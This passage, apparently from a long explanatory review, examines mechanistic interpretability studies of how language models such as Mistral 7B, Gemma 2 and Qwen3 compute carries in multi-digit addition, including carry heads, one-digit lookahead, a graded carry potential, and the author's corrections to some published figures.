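The benefit for Llama 2 is less certain, because two of the paper's tables give different figures. For ten-digit sums, one shows accuracy rising from 4.1% to 15.5%, and the other from 0.04% to 3.7%. The more detailed table shows the biggest gains at six and seven digits (from 36% to 66% and from 13% to 43%) and a slight loss at two and three, where the model already did well. Llama 2 and Mistral did better without spaces around the plus sign in the prompt, while Gemma worked well only with them, so the absolute accuracies don't rank the models fairly.

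### Misaligned columns

Even with every carry supplied, Mistral gets more than 60% of 20-digit sums wrong, perhaps partly because the reweighting controls the heads imperfectly. Carries can't be the whole problem in the unaided model either. A model that looks one column ahead, and guesses when that column's digits sum to nine, gets each carry right 95% of the time. If it made no other mistakes, it would get $0.95^9 = 63\%$ of ten-digit sums and $0.95^{19} = 38\%$ of 20-digit sums right. Unaided Mistral is not far below this on ten-digit sums, at 48%, but far below it on 20-digit sums, at 3%.

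Much of the difference comes from misalignment, in which the model adds a digit of one operand to a digit from a different column of the other. Peixu and colleagues sorted Mistral's errors on random sums into missing carries, extra carries, misalignments and plain mistakes in adding two digits. Missing carries were the most common error on short sums, but misalignments became more common as the numbers grew longer and eventually made up the vast majority. The reweighting corrects only the two kinds of carry error, so its advantage must shrink as the numbers get longer.

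Larger models make the same mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several widely used models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and give only the answer. They counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one operand by up to ten places. For 4321872 + 2615034, the right answer is 6936906. Shifting the second number one place to the right gives 43218720 + 2615034 = 45833754, so a wrong answer beginning with 458337 would count as misaligned. A random wrong answer would pass this test about one time in 50,000.

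Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all use single-digit tokens, usually misaligned the two numbers by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, usually misaligned them by three. In both cases the typical error is one token, which suggests that the models line up tokens and sometimes miscount them. In all five models, the second number nearly always shifted right relative to the first. Bie and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to write the longer number first, as people often do.

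The single-digit models also tended to misalign more often overall. Longer tokens may make this error less likely, perhaps because a 60-digit number takes only 20 three-digit tokens instead of 60 single-digit ones, which leaves fewer positions to confuse. The comparison can't show that the tokenizer is responsible, because it covers only a handful of models that also differ in size and training. Peixu and colleagues, following earlier work, suspect that the misalignment comes from how models encode token positions.

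A misaligned answer usually has almost every digit wrong, while a carry error often affects only one. Carry errors also seem to occur independently of each other. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close calls, columns whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. The number of close calls Gemma 3 27B got right before its first carry error was roughly what a constant, small chance of failure at each would produce. This pattern would be expected if the model computed each carry from nearby digits.

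### Fine-tuning for long chains

The models may rely on a single column because long chains are rare in ordinary text. To test this, Peixu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller and newer Gemma model, on a million sums for each chain length they studied. Of these sums, 30% had a carry that travelled through a chain, 30% had the same kind of chain without a carry, and 40% were random sums of up to 80 digits, to keep ordinary column addition reliable.

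After training on chains of up to ten columns, the model correctly answered 99.7% of sums with a carry at $d = 4$ and 91.7% at $d = 10$. The old heads still attended to the next column and handled short chains. The model had developed a second mechanism, with two new parts, for longer chains.

In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, the leading digits sum to 5 and the next three columns each sum to 9, so the carry that turns the 5 into a 6 starts in the tens column, where 3 and 7 make 10. At the equals sign, one head, which Peixu and colleagues call the target head, attends almost entirely to that 7. Another, the detection head, is active earlier, while the model reads the second number. At each digit, it fetches the matching digit of the first number, so both digits of a column are available at one position before the answer begins.

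The researchers suspect that the model then computes whether the digits in the column sum to more than nine, and that the target head uses the result to find the source of the carry. The model would also have to distinguish sums of exactly nine from smaller ones, as small models trained only on arithmetic do.

Switching off the detection head disrupted the target head's attention and sharply reduced accuracy on long chains, which supports the link between the two heads. The same pair appeared in a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, with the detection head in layer 7 and the target head in layer 24. The table gives accuracy on sums with a carry.

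| Switched off | Gemma 2 2B, $d = 2$ | Gemma 2 2B, $d = 4$ | Gemma 2 2B, $d = 10$ | Llama 2 7B, $d = 4$ | Llama 2 7B, $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Detection head | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| Target head | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 42.6% | 43.3% |
| Both | 99.5% | 44.1% | 48.1% | 41.5% | 40.1% |
| Random heads | 99.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 95.2% |

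Removing both heads does only slightly more harm than removing one, as expected if they work in sequence, because removing either would then interrupt the process. Accuracy at $d = 2$ stays near 100% because the older mechanism handles that case. All of these sums have a carry, so accuracy around 50% shows only that the models still carry about half the time with heads removed. Their accuracy on the partner sums would show whether they carry just as often when they shouldn't, as they would if they were guessing.

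The new mechanism doesn't extend to chains longer than those in training. Beyond the trained length, accuracy fell sharply both on sums with a carry and on sums without one, so the model was not just always carrying or never carrying. When Peixu and colleagues patched the model trained on chains of up to ten columns at $d = 12$, no head had a sizeable effect on the answer. They take this to mean that no head in the model fetches the carry from that far away. The random sums in training had up to 80 digits, so the model had been trained on long numbers, but not on chains this long.

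## One-digit lookahead in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2

The carry heads in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B attend to the column just to the right of the digit the model is about to write. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that a model uses only this column to decide on a carry, so it gets the carry right when the column determines it and guesses otherwise. They tested this rule mainly on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which all use single-digit tokens. The results support a weaker version in which the next column matters most by far, but all three models also use some information from the column after it.

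### The rule

Suppose a model is adding $k$ numbers and is about to write the digit in column $i$. Under the rule it knows the next column sum, $t_{i-1}$, but not the carry that arrives in that column from further right. The unknown carry is at least 0 and at most

$$c_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{9k}{10} \right\rfloor ,$$

which is what a column of $k$ nines passes on. The model works out the carry into column $i$ for both extremes:

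$$\left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

If the two results agree, they determine the carry. If they differ, the model picks either one with probability one half.

With two operands, $c_{\max}$ is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 4 + 9 = 13, or 14 with a carry from the units, so a 1 carries into the hundreds either way. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440.

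In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds could be 0 or 1, and the first digit could be 3 or 4. A model that follows the rule ignores the units, so it writes the correct 4 only half the time.

### Probes at the first answer digit

Baeumel and colleagues derived this rule by probing Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B just before the models wrote the hundreds digit. Linear probes could read the answer's hundreds digit with high accuracy. They were less accurate on the tens digit, and their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer. The researchers took this as evidence that the models do not use the units at this stage.

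The low figure for the units is weaker evidence than it looks. To write the hundreds digit, a model needs to know only whether the units produce a carry, not what the units digit of the answer is. An answer that ends in 2 can come from 1 + 1, which produces no carry, or from 7 + 5, which produces one.

If a vector encoded the units carry perfectly and nothing else about the units, the best probe would answer 0 when there is a carry and 9 when there is none, because 10 and 9 are the most common sums in the two cases. Nine of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 10 and ten add up to 9, so the probe would be right 19% of the time. An accuracy below 24% is therefore compatible with a vector that fully encodes the carry.

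The February 2025 preprint of the paper, which used the older Gemma 7B in place of Gemma 2, has a more relevant result. In it, Baeumel and colleagues also tested the probes separately on different carry situations. When the operands' tens digits add up to nine, the tens digit of the answer is 0 if the units send a carry and 9 if they don't, so a probe that can tell 0 from 9 has detected the carry from the units. The probes did worse on these sums than on others, which suggests that the models' information about the units is poor.

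### Five carry situations

The models' answers are a better test than the probes. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, with a different carry situation in each set, and checked how often the models got the hundreds digit right.

| Situation | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to nine | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
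| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to nine, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens sum to nine, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The rule correctly predicts where the errors are. The models are nearly perfect in the first three situations, where the tens column determines the carry, and make far more mistakes in the last two, where it doesn't.

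But the rule fails to predict the models' combined accuracy on those last two sets. A model that decides from the tens column alone can't tell the two sets apart, so its accuracies on them would add up to 1. They add up to 1.48 for Mistral, 1.74 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.43 for Gemma 2 2B. With 100 sums per set, chance could shift these totals by about 0.12 in either direction, so all three models clearly have some information about the units.

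Baeumel and colleagues noticed that Gemma 2 9B did better than expected on sums with a carry from the units, and they suggest that it tends to carry when uncertain. This tendency may well exist, since 94% is higher than 80%, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model that carried at random in 94% of cases would get only 6% of the sums without a carry right.

It is unclear how information about the units reaches the hundreds digit, since Peixu and colleagues found no single attention head in Mistral with much effect on sums of this kind.

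The models' wrong answers are also closer to the correct sum than they would be if the models followed the rule. Suppose a model begins its answer to 246 + 155 with 3 instead of 4. The rule would still give the correct tens digit, because the next column is the units, where 6 + 5 = 11 produces a carry, so the answer would be 301. According to Baeumel and colleagues, the models tend to write 391, which is only 10 away from the correct 401. Similarly, a model that wrongly begins 256 + 142 with a 4 tends to write 400 instead of 498, when the correct answer is 398. The first digit is part of the text by then, and the models seem to produce later digits that keep the whole number about right.

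Larger models make mistakes in similar places. Bie and colleagues took the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared it with the total of the next column, counting any carry into it. By far the two most common combinations were a digit one too low next to a total of 10 and a digit one too high next to a total of 9.

These errors look like those of a one-column lookahead, but only some of them fit the rule. A total of 10 can come from digits that sum to nine plus a carry, which the rule leaves undecided, or from 5 + 5 without a carry, which the rule treats as settled. In long random sums, digits that sum to nine account for only about 53% of the columns with a total of 9 or 10. A model that ignored distant columns would make errors only where the digits sum to nine, while a model with a blurred estimate of the total would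 also make errors in the rest of these columns. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded carry signal of roughly this second kind.

### Whether the rule sets an upper bound

In their published abstract, Baeumel and colleagues describe the one-digit lookahead as an upper bound on performance. To test this, they generated 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers with answers below 1000. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

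| Model | No solved example in the prompt | One solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Gemma 2 9B exceeds the paper's printed bound of 97.4%. The margin is larger once the bound is corrected to 95% to account for the true frequency of nines.

A model that uses only the next column can slightly exceed 95% accuracy, which is what it would get by guessing at random whether to carry when the tens digits sum to nine. In those cases, the units produce a carry 45% of the time, so never carrying is right 55% of the time and raises overall accuracy to 95.5%. The paper keeps answers below 1000, which removes some of the sums with a carry and raises the accuracy further, to about 96%. If the operands were drawn evenly, this is the highest accuracy possible on these sums without using the units digits.

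Gemma 2 9B is almost three points above this limit, too large a gap to be due to chance with 5,000 sums. Its accuracy on the five sets accounts for the result. If we weight each set by how often its situation occurs in random sums, Gemma 2 9B should get about 98% of first digits right, close to the 98.8% it achieved.

For Mistral the same calculation gives about 97%, but the model scored only 94%. The three-point gap must come from errors on sums that count as settled under the rule, though Mistral made no errors on the 300 test sums of that kind. The cause is unclear. Mistral's overall accuracy is close to the rule's 95% only because it does better than the rule on undecided sums and worse on settled ones, and the two differences roughly cancel out. An overall accuracy below the predicted figure is therefore poor evidence that a model follows the rule.

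### From three to eleven operands

With more operands, carries can be larger, and more column sums leave them undecided. With four operands, the carry from a column of nines is 3. Any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 could then reach the next ten or fall short of it, depending on what arrives from the right. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the column's total lies between 28 and 31 and the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the first digit is 8 or 9. (The answer is 901.)

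The paper again treats all column sums as equally likely. Of the 37 possible sums of four digits, 28 determine the carry and 9 don't, which gives a predicted accuracy of $(28 + 9 \times 0.5)/37 = 87.8\%$.

The correction is simple for any number of operands. A column sum leaves the carry undecided if its last digit is at least $10 - c_{\max}$. With random digits, that last digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, because whatever the other operands add up to, the last operand can shift it to each value equally often. The share of undecided sums is therefore $c_{\max}/10$, and a model that flips a coin in those cases gets the digit right with probability

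$$1 - \frac{c_{\max}}{20}.$$

For four operands, this is 85% instead of 88%. The table compares both predictions with the first-digit accuracies in the preprint, which gives exact figures for prompts without a solved example. The corrected column is not in the paper.

| Operands | Rule, as published | Rule, corrected | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
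| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% | 71.2% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% | 66.0% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 60% | 29.6% | 11.6% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 10.5% | 58.6% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 57.0% |

(The published figure for eleven operands contains a small slip. The paper counts 10 settled sums and 90 undecided ones, which gives 55%, not 54%.)

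Baeumel and colleagues consider the rule a very precise upper bound for the single-digit models. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma 7B stays fairly close to this bound up to about five operands, but falls far below it with more. Guessing between two digits, one of which is correct, gives the right answer at least half the time. With eleven operands, Mistral is right only about one time in twenty, so it must be making some other kind of mistake. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few sums with so many operands.

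The accuracy on whole answers suggests that these other mistakes begin much earlier. Sums of five three-digit numbers nearly always have four digits. A model following the rule would sometimes have to guess the carries into the thousands and the hundreds, but it could always work out the carry into the tens, because no carry enters the units column. If it made no other mistakes, it would get about $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of whole answers right. Mistral got 20% and Gemma 7B got 15%. With seven operands the rule would give 49%, and both models got less than 1%. Limited lookahead may contribute to these failures, but it can't be the main reason the models are so bad at adding many numbers.

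The coin flip is also a strange assumption when there are many operands, because the two possible carries are often far from equally likely. Suppose there are four operands. If the tens digits add up to 27, the column reaches 30 only if the units carry 3, which happens in 2% of random sums. If the tens digits add up to 29, a carry of 1 is enough, and the units carry at least that much 93% of the time. The odds are roughly even only when the column sum ends in 8.

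A model that used only the next column but always predicted the more likely carry would get about 95% of first digits right with four operands. With eleven, it would still get about 93%, even though nine in ten column sums leave the carry undecided in the paper's sense. A one-column lookahead therefore doesn't limit a model to 55%, which is the accuracy the corrected rule gives for one particular way of guessing.

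A close match between a model's accuracy curve and the corrected rule's is weak evidence that the model follows the rule. Llama 3 8B's first-digit accuracy falls along almost the same curve as the rule's, staying within four points of it from five operands onward, closer than either of the single-digit models. But Llama plainly doesn't follow the rule on short sums. On the five sets of two-operand sums, it got every hundreds digit right when the tens summed to nine, because it writes all three digits as one token and has to take the units into account.

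Averages over random sums can't show whether the models follow the rule or estimate the carry. A better test would separate multi-operand sums in which the next column determines the carry from those in which it doesn't, as the five sets do for two operands. If the models follow the rule, nearly all first-digit errors should be in the second group. If they estimate the carry, errors should be rare when the tens digits of four operands add up to 27 and common when they add up to 28. The rule doesn't predict this difference.

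### The tens circuit in Gemma 2 9B

The published version of *The Lookahead Limitation* adds an experiment inside Gemma 2 9B. It builds on digit circuits, which are groups of MLP neurons that each respond to one column of the sum. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for these neurons at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write the hundreds digit.

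They found a large hundreds circuit that runs from layer 28, where the operands' digits arrive, to the end of the model. On average, it includes 70–90% of the MLP neurons in each of these layers. The tens circuit is also large in layers 28 to 31 but then shrinks sharply. No neuron met the criterion for a units circuit. One would expect this pattern if the model is computing the hundreds digit, uses the tens digits briefly and does not use the units digits.

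The search found no units circuit, but this does not rule one out. To keep the columns separate, the researchers searched using only sums without carries, so the units digits never added up to more than nine. A neuron that activates only when the units produce a carry would have stayed inactive. Such neurons could help explain how Gemma 2 9B gets most of the undecided sums right.

To test whether the tens circuit supplies the carry, Baeumel and colleagues patched it in 200 pairs of sums. In one pair the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and received the tens circuit's values from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits add up to 12. They replaced only the values of the tens circuit in layers 28 to 31. There were three plausible outcomes:

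| First digit after the patch | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | The tens circuit does not affect the hundreds digit |
| 6 | The tens circuit supplies the carry and nothing else |
| 8 | The patch also brings over the hundreds digit of the other answer |

Across the pairs, the probability of the original digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (6) rose by 48.8. Nearly all the probability that the original digit lost went to the digit with a carry, leaving a net gain of less than one point for all other digits together. A patch that simply disrupted the model would have spread the probability more widely. The tens circuit therefore does pass on a carry when the tens digits produce one. (The same kind of patch in Llama 3 8B mostly leaves the hundreds digit unchanged.)

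The patch moves only about half of the probability, so the tens circuit may not be the only route. Some of the carry may pass through neurons below the selection threshold, or attention heads may add it directly to the residual stream. Carry heads in Gemma 7B fetch the digits of the next column, and similar heads in Gemma 2 9B may supply the digits from which the neurons compute the carry. The two experiments used different models and don't test this link.

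The experiment shows that Gemma 2 9B looks one column ahead, but it doesn't test whether the model looks further, because the tens digits alone decide the carry in every patch. A patch from 147 + 253 = 400 into 147 + 252 = 399 would test this, because the units decide whether the first digit is 3 or 4. If replacing the tens circuit's values changed the 3 to a 4, the circuit would also contain information about the carry from the units.

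## A graded carry signal in Qwen3 and Gemma 3

Under the one-column lookahead rule, the next column to the right either determines the carry or leaves the model to guess. Wen and colleagues instead propose that the model estimates the sum of all the columns to the right on a continuous scale, then rounds down to get the carry. They studied Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as it added three 10-digit numbers, and repeated parts of the work on Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. The models' errors cluster where this account predicts, but a model that used only the next column and guessed sensibly would make almost the same errors on these sums. The results therefore don't establish how many columns to the right the models use.

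### The carry potential

With $t_i$ again standing for the column sum, the carry potential of column $i$ is

$$\Phi_i = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \dots + \frac{t_0}{10^i} .$$

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Its whole-number part, 1, is the carry. This gives the exact carry for any number of operands, because the potential is the total of everything to the right of the column, measured in units of that column. Here that total is 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds.

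The digits after the potential's decimal point are the digits of the correct answer still to come, in this case 51. They start with a 9 if the potential is less than 0.1 below a whole number, and with a 0 if it is less than 0.1 above a whole number.

Wen and colleagues suppose that the model has only a noisy estimate of the potential, $\hat\Phi = \Phi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model rounds this estimate down, so it gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If $\delta$ is the decimal part of the true potential, the probability of a wrong carry is

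$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term is the chance that the carry comes out too low, the second that it comes out too high. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the probability of an error is 50% at a whole number, 16% at a distance of 0.05, 2% at a distance of 0.1, and practically zero halfway between two whole numbers.

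An error printed in the paper illustrates this. Asked for 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, the model wrote 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first six digits are correct, but the seventh is 9 instead of 8. The potential at that column is 0.899, so there should be no carry, but an estimate just over 0.1 too high would produce one.

Wen and colleagues cut off each answer at its first wrong digit. Otherwise the three zeros after the 9 would count as further errors, even though the first error probably caused them.

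### Where the errors fall

Wen and colleagues calculated the potential at every digit of 10,000 sums and plotted how often Qwen3-4B was off by one against the potential. The error rate peaked where the potential was near 1 or 2 and was lowest around 1.5. The best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. At the fifth digit of the answer, which they examined most closely, 93% of all errors were off by one.

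Most of the carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in larger models fall in the same region, because they occur next to columns that total 9 or 10, where the potential is between 0.9 and 1.1.

The formula describes where the errors occur better than how many there are. With random operands, the decimal part of the potential is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Averaged over this range, the formula gives an error rate of about $0.8\,\sigma$ per digit, or 4% for a noise level of 0.05. If wrong carries were the only errors and occurred independently, the fitted noise would determine the share of fully correct answers. The fourth column of the table gives this prediction, which is not in the paper.

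| Model | Digits per operand | Fitted noise | Whole answers right, from the noise alone | Whole answers right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.05 | 67% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 0.05 | 61% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 0.07 | 56% | 32% |

The prediction is close for Qwen3-8B, but the two smaller models get far fewer answers right than their noise levels imply. Either their noise varies too much between columns or sums for a single value to describe it, or they make many errors of another kind. Wen and colleagues say that noise determines arithmetic errors, which is too strong a claim for these two models.

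With four and five operands, the error rate still peaked near whole numbers, but the fitted noise rose to 0.12 and 0.25, respectively. At 0.25, the formula gives a wrong carry in about a fifth of all columns, sometimes even when the potential is halfway between two whole numbers. The first and last digits of the answer don't follow the pattern. This is expected for the last digit, because no carry enters the units column.

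The pattern also appeared in a partly trained version of a small model that Quirke and colleagues had trained only on addition. In the fully trained version, the vectors for different digits formed more isolated clusters. Quirke and colleagues found that their accurate models compute each column's carry as a yes-or-no value and apply the final result in a single step. A graded signal may therefore be an intermediate stage that general-purpose models don't get past because they see too few hard sums.

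Multiplication doesn't seem to work this way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) fitted the same formula to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, but it fit worse than a flat line ($R^2 = -1.74$). The potential can reach 17 in these products, but stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers. When the model got the tens digit wrong, it was off by an even number 93% of the time, so most of these errors can't be off-by-one carries.

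### How this differs from one-column lookahead

Take two sums in which the tens digits add up to nine and the units send a carry. For 147 + 255 = 402, the potential at the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. For 149 + 259 = 408, it is 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08. With a noise level of 0.05, the model misses the carry if the noise is below −0.02 in the first sum and below −0.08 in the second, so the probabilities are

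$$Q(0.02/0.05) = Q(0.4) \approx 34\%, \qquad Q(0.08/0.05) = Q(1.6) \approx 5\% .$$

The lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues treats the two sums alike, because it uses only the tens digits. The same contrast appears when no carry is due:

| Sum | Units sum | Potential | Chance of a wrong carry, noise 0.05 | Chance of a wrong carry, lookahead rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 + 251 = 392 | 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 50% |
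| 147 + 252 = 399 | 9 | 0.99 | 42% | 50% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 12 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 149 + 259 = 408 | 18 | 1.08 | 5% | 50% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the noise level comes from a different task, the addition of three 10-digit numbers. Still, averaged over random units digits, a noise level of 0.05 would give the right hundreds digit in 68% of sums where the tens add up to nine and the units send a carry, and in 76% of those where the units don't. Gemma 2 2B scored close to this, with 68% and 75% on the two matching test sets of Baeumel and colleagues. This close match must be partly luck, since nobody has fitted the noise level to that model, and Mistral 7B's 77% and 71% fit less well. But the graded account explains why these models do better than guessing and still make many errors.

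Keeping the tens sum at nine and sorting the answers by the units sum can distinguish the two accounts. A model that ignores the units should carry equally often whatever they add up to. A model that uses a graded estimate with a noise level of 0.05 should carry 2% of the time when the units add up to 0, 50% when they add up to 10, and 95% when they add up to 18. A model that worked out the carry exactly would always carry when the units add up to 10 or more, and never otherwise. The published accuracies don't break down the errors this way.

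The results for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 can't replace this test, because with three operands the two accounts make nearly the same predictions. The columns beyond the next one add between 0 and 0.3 to the potential, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for random digits. If a model read only the next column sum, divided it by ten and added 0.15 for the remaining columns, its estimate of the potential would typically be off by 0.05, which is the noise level that Wen and colleagues found in both Qwen3 models.

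Such a model would also make its errors when its estimate is near a whole number. If the next column adds up to 19, the model estimates 2.05 and carries 2, which is wrong when that column receives no carry. If the next column adds up to 18, the model estimates 1.95 and carries 1, which is wrong when that column receives a carry of 2. For random digits, the error rate at a distance $d$ from a whole number is about $(1 - 10d)^2/2$ up to $d = 0.1$ and zero beyond that.

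| Distance from a whole number | Noisy rounding, noise 0.05 | Next column only, best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 12.5% |
| 0.08 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 0% |

These two curves would be hard to tell apart in a plot of real errors. The "noise" in Qwen3 may come largely from columns that the model doesn't read. But the fit is evidence against the coin flip in the original lookahead rule, which would produce much wider peaks, with an error rate of about 25% at a distance of 0.1.

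Two observations don't fit a model that reads only the next column and guesses well from it. In the 12-digit error above, the next column adds up to 7. The largest possible incoming carry, 2, would bring it only to 9, so a model that read the column correctly would have ruled out a carry. The noise also grows too fast as operands are added. Unread columns alone would raise its standard deviation only to 0.058 with four operands and 0.065 with five, far below the fitted 0.12 and 0.25. Something else must get worse with more operands, perhaps the model's reading of the next column. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's attention is spread over more digits.

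### Maps and probes of the final layer

Wen and colleagues got the idea of a graded signal from two-dimensional maps of Qwen3-4B's final-layer vectors. The vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit the model can write, and the incoming carry divides each cluster. Vectors with the same column sum form a thread that runs from one cluster to the next as the potential rises. If the column sum is 1, for example, the thread runs from the digit 1 (no carry) through 2 to 3. Most wrong answers lie in the gaps between clusters.

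A simpler linear method showed the ten clusters but not the threads. Wen and colleagues also compared the original 2,560-dimensional vectors and found that they too are ordered by potential, except on the threads that would have to connect the distant clusters for 9 and 0. The order along the threads is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the maps. It could still come from the next column sum alone, which determines the potential to within about 0.05.

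Linear probes at the fifth digit of the answer could read several quantities from the same final-layer vector:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

The test contained carries of 0, 1 and 2 in equal numbers. On such a test, the next column sum alone predicts about 96% of carries correctly, so the 96.8% for the carry is not strong evidence that the model uses all the columns to the right.

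To test whether the order along a thread affects the output, Wen and colleagues pushed final-layer vectors along it. They took vectors with a column sum ending in 3, for which a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. The direction of the push ran from the average vector for a correct 4 to the average vector for a correct 5. They report the push needed to change the digit in four cases:

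| Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Potential | Push that changes the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

The two borderline cases flip with smaller pushes, as the graded account predicts. However, the final layer comes immediately before the output, so a direction from "writes 4" to "writes 5" would change a 4 into a 5 whether or not it encoded a carry. The link between the potential and how easily a case flips is more informative, because the potential depends only on the operands, but the evidence for it is just four cases on one thread.

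### Correcting the model with two probes

Wen and colleagues also used probes to correct Qwen3-4B's answers. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another estimates the potential. If the model's digit doesn't match the column sum plus a plausible carry, a program replaces it with the digit the probes imply. When the program accepted any carry consistent with a potential within 0.1 of the estimate, the share of correct digits rose from 86.3% to 89.6%.

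To find the weaker of the two signals, the researchers replaced one probe's reading at a time with the true value. Accuracy reached 96.0% with the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column sum. They conclude that the noisy carry signal is the main bottleneck.

However, the comparison mostly measures the accuracy of the probes. It allowed no tolerance around the estimated potential, so the program always outputs the digit that the two readings imply, regardless of what the model wrote. The 96.0% is therefore the accuracy of the column-sum probe, and the 90.5% is the accuracy of the potential probe after rounding. Their product is 86.9%, almost the same as the 86.7% that the method achieved with both probes. A probe trained directly on the carry might have narrowed the gap, since at the fifth digit such a probe was more accurate than the rounded potential (96.8% against 92.1%).

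Supplying the true carry repaired 69% of the digits that the model got wrong, and supplying the true column sum repaired 65%. If the model had added nearly all of these columns correctly and failed only on the carry, the true carry should have repaired nearly all of them. Another probe suggests that the model added somewhat more of the columns correctly. It read the full column sum at the fifth digit with 89% accuracy on a test in which half of the model's digits were wrong, so it must have been right on at least 78% of the wrong ones. Carries are probably still the main cause of the errors, because many are off by exactly one, but a substantial minority may start with the column sum.

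### From attention to output

Through layer 23 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, probes could decode almost nothing about the column sum or the next digit. At layer 24 both suddenly became decodable, and the estimate of the potential also improved. The model's own output step could not decode the digit until about layer 30. So for roughly six layers, the vector contains the digit in a form the model has not yet converted into a token.

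Wen and colleagues also probed the outputs of the attention and MLP layers separately. The carry became readable in steps, with the sharpest gains in the attention outputs and mostly later gains in the MLP outputs. This fits the idea that attention heads bring in the carry information, as the carry heads do in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. But the experiment did not identify any such heads in Qwen3 or test the effect of removing them. The only direct interventions were in the final layer, after the model had already worked out the digit, so the circuit that computes the potential, if there is one, is still unknown.

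All of these experiments used single-digit tokens, which let the researchers match each vector to one column of the sum. Wen and colleagues expect a similar geometry in models with multi-digit tokens, with the carry signals of several columns mixed in one vector, but they did not test this.

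## Computing three digits inside one token in Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Unlike Qwen3 and Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have to compute all three digits of an answer, and the carries between them, in one forward pass. This makes the step harder, but it also lets the model use the units digit to help compute the other two.

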